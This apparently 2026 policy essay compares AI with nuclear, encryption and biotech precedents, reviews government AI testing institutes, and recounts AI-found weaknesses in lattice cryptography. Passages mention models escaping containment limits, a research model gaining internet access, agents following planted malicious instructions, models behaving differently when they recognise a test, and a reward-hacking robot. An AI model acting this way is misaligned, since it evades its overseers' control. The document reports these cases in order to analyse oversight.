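The standard human benchmark is the superforecasters, a small group who stood out for accuracy in a tournament with more than 2,000 participants. In November 2025 *AIA Forecaster* presented an AI system and reported that it had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public test. By July 2026 several systems had done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the first time, one also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are a better test of judgement than questions about economic statistics or share prices.

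The superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing the AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

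A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem because people and AI systems compete on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 results were still human.

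AI systems can now monitor thousands of questions at once, far more than any team of analysts could. But these tests measure accuracy on questions that resolve within months and come up often enough to score. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of 20 quiet years is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If the yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent. Twenty quiet years therefore do little to show which forecast is right, whether a person or a machine made it. The dispute over bird flu research had the same difficulty.

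Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting the steps towards a disaster, such as whether a particular group will recruit microbiologists within a year. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust their judgement about the steps, but it would not show how often those steps end in an attack.

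## How far do these cases resemble AI?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting disasters that have never happened, so people who worry about AI often ask which earlier technology it resembles. Nuclear weapons are the most popular answer, but how well any comparison fits depends on the stage of the technology. Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in some important ways, because both require expensive equipment in large buildings, but a model whose weights have been published spreads more like encryption software.

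### Allen and Chan's comparison

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with four earlier technologies in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for the research agency of the American intelligence services. They wanted American policy to preserve the country's technological lead, support peaceful use and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their comparison used five features:

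- **Destructive potential:** how much harm the technology can do
- **Cost:** how much money it takes to acquire a useful version
- **Complexity:** how much skill and organisation it takes
- **Dual use:** how far civilian and military uses overlap
- **Difficulty of monitoring:** how hard it is for outsiders to see what someone is doing with it

In simplified form, the technologies compare as follows:

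| | Nuclear | Aerospace | Cyber | Biotechnology | AI, as seen in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | Very high | High | Lower, but growing | Very high for some pathogens | High, possibly extreme |
| Cost | Very high | High | Low for simple attacks | Low and falling | Varied, potentially low |
| Complexity | High | High | Varied | High, but falling | Varied, potentially low |
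| Dual use | Moderate | High | High | High | High |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | High |

Allen and Chan suggested that AI might be a worst case, with effects on war that rivalled those of nuclear weapons but with the low cost and poor visibility of hacking tools. They drew five lessons:

- Radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies, as when American officials proposed an international owner for the world's dangerous nuclear plants.
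- Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them. An early ban on aerial bombing failed to prevent air war.
- Governments must both promote and restrain commercial activity. Britain failed to restrain it when it sold jet engines to the Soviet Union.
- Governments must set formal goals for safety and provide the people, money and authority to meet them.
- The national interest changes with the technology. As biological weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, the United States had more to gain from renouncing them.

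The ban on aerial bombing began in 1899, when governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years. They then let the ban expire, as Simonite (2017) notes in a Wired article on the study. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and bombing became routine in the First World War. Allen told Wired that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible", and that the world's militaries had decided AI was one of them.

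The example does not support so strong a conclusion. Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1899, so the governments were giving up a weapon whose value they could not yet judge. Biological weapons are potentially powerful too, and most governments have done without them for half a century. Armed forces may find it hard to resist weapons that work reliably and fit their plans, and biological weapons did neither.

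In 1946 the British government allowed the Rolls-Royce Nene, one of the best jet engines of its day, to be sold to the Soviet Union for civilian use. Soviet engineers copied it, and their version powered the MiG-15 fighter, which shot down American aircraft in the Korean War. Britain could not enforce the civilian-use condition once the engines had arrived. The Soviet Union would probably have developed a comparable engine eventually, so the sale mainly saved it time.

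### What has changed since 2017

Allen and Chan gave AI one entry for each feature. By 2026 the entries for cost, complexity and monitoring make sense only if they distinguish between making a frontier model and using one that somebody has released:

| | Training a frontier model | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high | Low to moderate |
| Complexity | High, with large specialist teams | Low |
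| Difficulty of monitoring | Moderate | Very high |

Training has become easier to monitor because it has grown so large. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible. Once outsiders have identified a data centre, an agreement could oblige its operator to hand over logs of how it was used. Allen and Chan's entry on monitoring is therefore now too pessimistic about training, though it is still right about models running on private machines.

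Experts can also describe AI's destructive potential more specifically than before. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists the harms they now expect malicious users to attempt, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation. Only the entry for dual use needs no revision.

### Vermeer's scheme

In his 2024 RAND report, Vermeer avoids choosing a single precedent. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, then matches forms of governance to three ways in which AI might develop:

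| If AI proves to be | Closest precedent | Suitable governance |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on physical inputs that officials can control | Nuclear technology | International agreements and monitoring |
| Low in risk | The internet | Mostly private standards bodies, with public funding where business will not invest |
| Dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering | Norms that researchers and trusted public bodies work out together |

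Encryption is a warning about technology that is dangerous but cheap. Governments will be tempted to control such technology strictly, but Vermeer expects these controls to fail if they depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. He also warns against policies that set national security against the economy.

Officials can use the scheme to see which facts would change the right policy. Training a frontier model currently fits the nuclear row fairly well, and open-weight models fit the genetic engineering row, so a government may need both kinds of policy at once.

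Vermeer's advice is least reassuring for dangerous but cheap technology, because shared norms do not stop people who ignore them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, despite Chinese regulations and earlier warnings from scientists. Other researchers knew of the work but did not stop it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer thinks the pause of 1974 worked because the researchers were few and argued mainly about technical safety, whereas human gene editing raised ethical questions and involved more people and money. Commercial interests in AI are even greater. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training powerful models, developers ignored it, including many who had signed.

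The internet is also an awkward model for governing low-risk technology. Vermeer notes that its designers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start, but the danger to infrastructure emerged much later. Officials in the 1970s could reasonably have judged the internet low-risk and left it to private bodies. By the time they recognised the danger, companies owned most of the networks and resisted binding rules. Anyone who classes a form of AI as low-risk would need to recheck that classification often.

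### What Hatz found in 43 studies

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, examined how scholars use the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out works that made no recommendations, or that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The 43 that remained deal with four problem areas:

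- **Early development of a powerful technology.** Ord argues from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. Rivals would probably be close behind.
- **International security and strategy.** Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
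- **International institutions and agreements.** Hickey concludes from a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles that verification requires inspectors to be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Wasil and colleagues would make developers show that certain risks stay below set limits, as nuclear regulators do. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator of a plant responsible for accidents, caps what it owes and requires insurance.

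Hatz mainly argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, for discussing rivalry between states, and cautionary examples, including the failed Baruch Plan of 1946. It also makes ambitious policies easier to discuss, because respected people once proposed equally ambitious ones.

Her selection rules made this conclusion more likely. Scholars who set out to find lessons in nuclear history were likely to find some, and the rules excluded critics who dismissed the comparison in only a few words. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but it provides little evidence of how often their lessons are right.

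### Two objections, and how well Hatz answers them

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, name three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses across the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven.

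They conclude that work on nuclear-style institutions takes time away from more practical measures. They prefer to build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are also analogies, and they don't always imply milder regulation. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, a power over companies that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has never had.

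Hatz could accept all three differences and still defend the cautionary lessons, since these often depend on the differences. Her defence works less well for borrowed concepts. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which the threat of sabotage would deter any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. The idea comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that an attack would bring retaliation. A country would know that it had suffered a nuclear attack, but to threaten sabotage at the right moment, it would need to know how close a rival was to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies were bad at judging how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. People who borrow a concept can therefore assume a similarity they have not checked.

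Gibbons objects to how the comparison affects policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to race for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The following February the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials have described AI competition as a race even though, as Hatz reports, scholars tend to agree that it is not an arms race as a whole.

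This weakens her argument that nuclear history usefully widens the range of policies people will consider, because that history lends respectability to crash programmes as well as to international control. Officials who invoke the Manhattan Project may overlook that it began as a race with a German programme that had already fallen behind.

Gibbons does find one use for the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the heads of a few AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. In both cases many people think one person should not have so much power. The harm from AI is less direct, because it comes from what other people do with a model after its release. Gibbons criticises the way officials use the comparison, but she supports Hatz's general claim by drawing a lesson from such a limited similarity.

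### An IAEA for AI

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear plants. Altman and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, have also cited the IAEA as an example. Such an agency could set standards, carry out research and inspect data centres.

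Inspectors could check chips against a data centre's records, much as the IAEA checks nuclear material, but this would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original would still be there. According to Hatz's studies, AI also changes faster than international bodies can respond, private companies do most of the work, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

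A similar bargain over AI would also be harder to strike. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear power. Vermeer suggests an AI agency would have to assure countries that they could enjoy the benefits of AI without building their own frontier models. But a country that accepted might depend on foreign suppliers across much of its economy, far more than it would by buying reactor fuel from abroad.

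Inspection also reveals secrets, which was one reason the Soviet Union resisted it in 1946. In a later example that Daley describes, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which needed inspection most.

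Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. Special chips might use cryptography to prove how they were used without revealing the training method. He warns that progress on one problem can worsen another. For example, better analysis of the logs would catch more cheating, but it would also let each side infer more of the other's secrets, making both less willing to share the logs. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expects a permanent lead in AI has less reason to accept limits or give warning.

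*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises experts to prepare the technical side of verification even while a political agreement looks unlikely. Coded locks on nuclear weapons support this advice, since they were adopted quickly once politicians wanted them. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would also help an international agency, because it would have little to check in a country that kept no records of its own.

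### Chips as the new uranium

The case for treating chips like uranium depends on how few companies make them. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines TSMC relies on, and Nvidia in the United States leads in design. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn therefore expect export controls to give only a temporary advantage. They are probably right, though a few years could be valuable if a government used them to prepare.

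Chips differ from uranium in ways that smuggling does not explain. They are not radioactive, so inspectors would find hidden ones harder to detect. They also become more productive as software improves. The critical mass of uranium-235 depends on physics, and bomb designers can reduce it only so far. No similar limit is known for the computing needed to give a model a certain ability. If better methods halve that amount every d years, then after t years it falls from C₀ to

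C = C₀ × 2^(−t/d)

Suppose the computation needed to produce a given ability halves every year, and an agreement requires developers to declare every training run above a fixed size. After three years, a run one-eighth that size would produce the same ability, and its developer would not have to declare it. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities.

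The release of open-weight models is a more serious problem. Each atomic bomb needs its own uranium, whereas one training run can supply any number of users. An agency might track every chip in a data centre and still lose control of the model once the developer put the weights online. Users need far fewer chips to run the model than it took to train, and nobody can recall the copies. Gibbons quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" to such a release in the nuclear world. The closest match is probably the free encryption software of the 1990s.

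Encryption is also an imperfect match. Academics had published the mathematics before the government could act, while a new frontier model starts as a file that its developer can guard. Chip controls combined with good security for model weights could therefore limit who has the most capable models for a while. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this would matter much if the open-weight models that soon follow are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. Their doubt is well founded for common uses, but it applies less to abilities that only the newest models have, where even a short delay would give defenders time to prepare.

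### Problems of method

Comparisons like these rely on very few cases. Rating a technology as high or low on each of Allen and Chan's five features gives 32 (2⁵) possible profiles. Four past technologies can fill at most four of them, so a new one will probably have no exact match. The cases are also not fully independent, because the American government handled all of them, often in the same decades and with ideas carried over from one to another.

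We also cannot know from history what would have happened under a different policy. Vermeer recalls President Kennedy's prediction that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine countries have them today. Some credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the low number, but Kennedy may also have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Anyone who recommends a similar treaty for AI assumes that the nuclear one deserves much of the credit.

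People can also choose a comparison because it supports a policy they already favour. Those who want international control cite the IAEA, those who want a national effort cite the Manhattan Project, and those who want light regulation cite the internet. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. This shifts attention from a single catastrophe to disruption that spreads through society, such as disinformation and political polarisation.

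Allen and Chan chose which features to compare before they chose the cases, which makes it harder to pick cases that suit a conclusion. But the choice of features also affects the answer. If they had included ease of copying, nuclear weapons would have looked less relevant and encryption more so. Another safeguard is to look for implications that the person making the comparison would not welcome. Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, for example, implies government ownership and secrecy that spies will defeat. Hatz adds that scholars have shifted their attention from the events of the 1940s to later treaties and regulation, and that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

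### An attempt to combine history with foresight

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that used the past differently. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, held the one-day event in Washington in June 2024. Participants used backcasting, which means imagining a desirable future and working out what steps could lead to it. The organisers feared that people would struggle to imagine changes as large as AI might bring, so they added historical cases to make the discussion both bolder and more realistic.

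The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They received two scenarios set in 2045. In Rising Choir, AI supports local production and direct democracy in a highly decentralised society. In The Singularis, people with AI-enhanced abilities live in harmony with people who declined enhancement. The participants then had to explain what had happened between 2025 and 2030, how later events had unfolded, and which surprises had helped or hindered.

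The historical cases came from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and covered machines that replaced workers, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. AI is a general-purpose technology, so these cases suit it better than the atomic bomb does, which answers one of Horowitz and Kahn's objections. The participants discussed more flexible regulation, international cooperation and the danger of monopoly in AI. These ideas are sensible but familiar, and people might well have raised them without studying any history.

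Lempert and colleagues thought the cases had stretched participants' imaginations and kept the discussion realistic, but the workshop had no comparison group, and most participants already had ties to RAND or the institute. The organisers recommend that future workshops involve a wider range of people, let them write their own scenarios and measure what the history contributes. A future workshop could give the same scenarios to several groups, supply the historical cases to only some of them, and have judges compare the resulting plans without knowing which groups had received the cases. The workshop deliberately excluded catastrophes, so it did not test whether history helps people recognise a danger early.

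## How have governments recognised and responded to AI risks so far?

In autumn 2023, the American and British governments formally accepted that AI might help people attack computers or make biological weapons, or might act outside its developers' control. Within days, both had announced institutes to test models for these dangers. The institutes needed companies' consent to test unreleased models, and governments still learn of most AI dangers from tests the companies run themselves.

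### Who gave the first warnings

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues warned that AI would do enough of the skilled work in cyberattacks to let hackers attack many targets carefully. Hackers had previously had to choose between crude attacks on many targets and careful attacks on a few, because careful attacks took skilled people. Britain's AI testing institute later found that the models it tested completed about one in ten apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

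OpenAI warned about biological weapons in March 2023, in an account of the dangers of its model GPT-4. Experts who tested the model found that it could shorten the search for obscure information but was not enough to give anyone a weapon. That July, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

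The evidence since then has been mixed. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams that planned a simulated attack with a chatbot's help did no better than teams with only the internet. By April 2025 a leading model scored 44 per cent on a test of practical virology problems, where expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A month later Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice. But in a randomised trial that summer, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Models seem to supply expert advice before they can replace tacit knowledge. No large attack of the kind Amodei described is publicly known, but that does not refute his forecast, which concerned what AI would make possible.

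Amodei also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), the first detailed warning about AI agents to fit the learning systems then in use. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it learns to close its eyes. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, had warned in 1960 that machines might pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop them. His warning came too early to test, as Szilard's had before the discovery of fission.

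None of these warnings did for AI what the MAUD report had done for the bomb, and in 2023 officials had no credible estimate of when a model would become dangerous or what it could do. They were more impressed by ChatGPT, which they could try themselves, and by the people who were worried. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A film also played a small part, as in 1983. At Camp David, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and an aide later said it had given him more to worry about. His staff were already working on AI policy when he saw it.

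### What the testing institutes can do

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It named all three dangers in its definition of the models that concerned the government. Developers had to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their red-team tests. A leading chip of the time managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would have reached the threshold in

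10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

Only a few companies could afford that. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The British AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force that the government had set up with £100 million earlier in 2023. The American one belonged to NIST, the successor to the bureau that Congress had put in charge of civilian computer security in 1988. In a typical test, officials give a model hacking exercises and count how many it completes, ask it questions that working biologists find hard, and try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. They can also check whether it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to new models before release. Neither institute could force a company to provide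 a model or block a model's release.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its work on cyber and biological dangers, although the new name suggested a retreat from safety. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), issued that July, told the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan also called for including AI in the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents and encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

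Officials can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. In September 2025 CAISI reported on DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run itself. It found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

In June 2026 Trump signed the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an order that provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. Secret tests make sense for dangerous abilities, because a published test can show people what to look for and lets developers train models to pass it. But outsiders cannot tell whether secret tests are any good. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for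 reviewing frontier models, because Congress was trying to write rules on the same subject.

Legislators elsewhere have gone further. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

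### Who finds the danger

The American government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, paid their engineers and held their test results. Frontier AI models belong to companies, so officials usually learn of a model's dangers from its developer, which has to look for them and choose to report them.

In the summer of 2026, laboratories disclosed that models had escaped the limits set for them. In July, the OECD's incident monitor also recorded that AI agents had been involved in attacks on technology companies (OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026)), though its entries are machine-generated and do not represent the organisation's views. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. The company later halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September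 to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes changes OpenAI had made. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

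The pause resembles the Air Force's decision after the Goldsboro crash to withdraw a type of bomb from deployment until the bombs had a safety modification. But after Goldsboro, engineers at a separate government laboratory could examine the bombs and argue with the Air Force about them, whereas most public information about OpenAI's containment failure comes from OpenAI itself.

The US government owned its nuclear weapons but was sometimes slow to make them safer. Some bombs were not protected until 23 years after the Goldsboro accident. AI companies can change their own practices much faster. But once President Kennedy was convinced that locks were needed, he could order them for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. Voluntary agreements give officials no similar power over a frontier model.

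### The Accord, the Paris Call and the United Nations

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

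That description was fair in September, but the administration has since added deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them. Even so, outside audits should make it harder for a company to overlook a problem in its own tests.

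International commitments are weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. Bohr and the Chicago scientists had asked for something similar before the first atomic bomb was used, and governments took until 1968 to agree on a much narrower treaty.

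### Seventeen days in November

The best-documented fast response to an AI discovery concerns encryption. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA by quickly finding the primes behind a public key. Nobody has built one, but the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and an attack becomes possible in z years, then some secrets will come out too early if

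x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay private for ten years, a hospital needs four years to change its systems, and the attack is twelve years away. Any records it sends under the old system in the last two years of the changeover will become readable before their ten years are up.

NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a basic version of the underlying problem, a user picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes a table of numbers A together with

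b = As + e

where e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover s. With them, every equation is slightly wrong, and the errors build up as an attacker combines equations. To keep the keys short, ML-KEM and ML-DSA build the table from regular blocks, each of which a computer can generate from just 256 numbers.

An unreleased Claude model at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. For a fixed number of blocks, the computation it needs grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of a block, whereas the computation needed for earlier attacks was believed to grow exponentially. The difference is large in principle. If the algorithm needed exactly n^(log₂ n) operations, which equals 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)², doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the exponent from 64 to 81, while the exponent of an exponential attack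 would double.

The real algorithm requires vastly more computation than this simplified formula shows. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The attack is much slower than known methods, which are themselves impractically slow. Stronger versions of the standards also add blocks but keep n at 256, so the attack's better growth in n does not translate directly into a threat. The group still expected the attack to improve soon, but could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice.

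The events took less than three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic sends drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government |
| 28 November | The Guardian reports that AI laboratories are holding significant findings about cryptography |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and the review group publishes its assessment |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its standards |

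The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest versions they could support, and design systems so that they could quickly replace one method with another. It also wanted NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics. The other three papers supported this by strengthening the case for lattices without the regular blocks. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, NIST had already chosen a backup that does not use lattices.

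NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with the most critical systems. It had taken seventeen days from the first drafts to assess the result and respond publicly.

### Why the response was fast

Cryptographers could check Anthropic's mathematics themselves instead of trusting the company, much as laboratories had checked the Soviet bomb debris in 1949. A claim that a model might help a terrorist is harder to check, because it depends on what a real person would do with the model.

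The experts also had practice. In June 2026, Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed signature method, about a weakness in it. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, together with one on a weakened form of AES, a very common cipher. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stated that neither finding affected any system in use. The designers withdrew HAWK seventeen hours after publication, but as qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, they had already had weeks to examine the attack.

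Most importantly, the officials who responded in December were speeding up an existing plan to replace old encryption. NIST had spent eight years choosing the new standards, and an order in June 2026 had set federal deadlines for adopting them. The government took about 22 years to respond to the danger from quantum computers, measured from Shor's discovery in 1994 to the start of NIST's competition.

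Agreement was also easier because the news was good. NIST did not have to withdraw a standard or ask anyone to spend money on a plan they had not already accepted. Agreement would have been much harder to reach if there had been a practical attack.

### The findings that nobody has published

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to the new post-quantum standards. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies backed the call. A cryptographer quoted by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption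 Threat* said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Many people confused these discoveries with the lattice results. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and absent from the new standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

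Neither the companies nor the government has said which methods are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that it is not publicly known whether the discoveries break these methods or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them. Without these details, people spread rumours that banks and much of the internet would soon be defenceless. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

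In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises NIST for naming no algorithms and apparently addressing only the published research. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, provided more technical guidance. This reflects the division of responsibility that Congress created in 1988. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, but there is no public evidence either way.

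Secrecy about how the attacks work is easy to defend, because owners cannot replace encryption across the internet in a few weeks. It is harder to justify keeping secret which systems are affected, because civilian owners need to know what to replace first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA published a list of encryption methods for operators of its most sensitive systems to find and remove. The list does not prove that any of these methods is weak, since none was approved for those systems anyway. Attackers can still use it to guess which ones are, and civilian owners also have to guess.

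The companies will not publish the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside can work out how long the government took to warn the public.

### Six or seven months behind

Anthropic and OpenAI could delay the spread of these findings because they controlled the models that had produced them, but that control is temporary. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the most advanced models in cyber ability. If a company releases a model with a new hacking ability in January, anyone may be able to download a comparable model by August and remove its safeguards.

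The government's deadlines are much longer. Under the June order, agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything. Attackers with open-weight models might find the same weaknesses well before then.

The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI measured general cyber ability, and discovering new mathematics may be much harder. The models that found the weaknesses were also unreleased, so open-weight developers may be further behind them than the figure suggests. But the two laboratories found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

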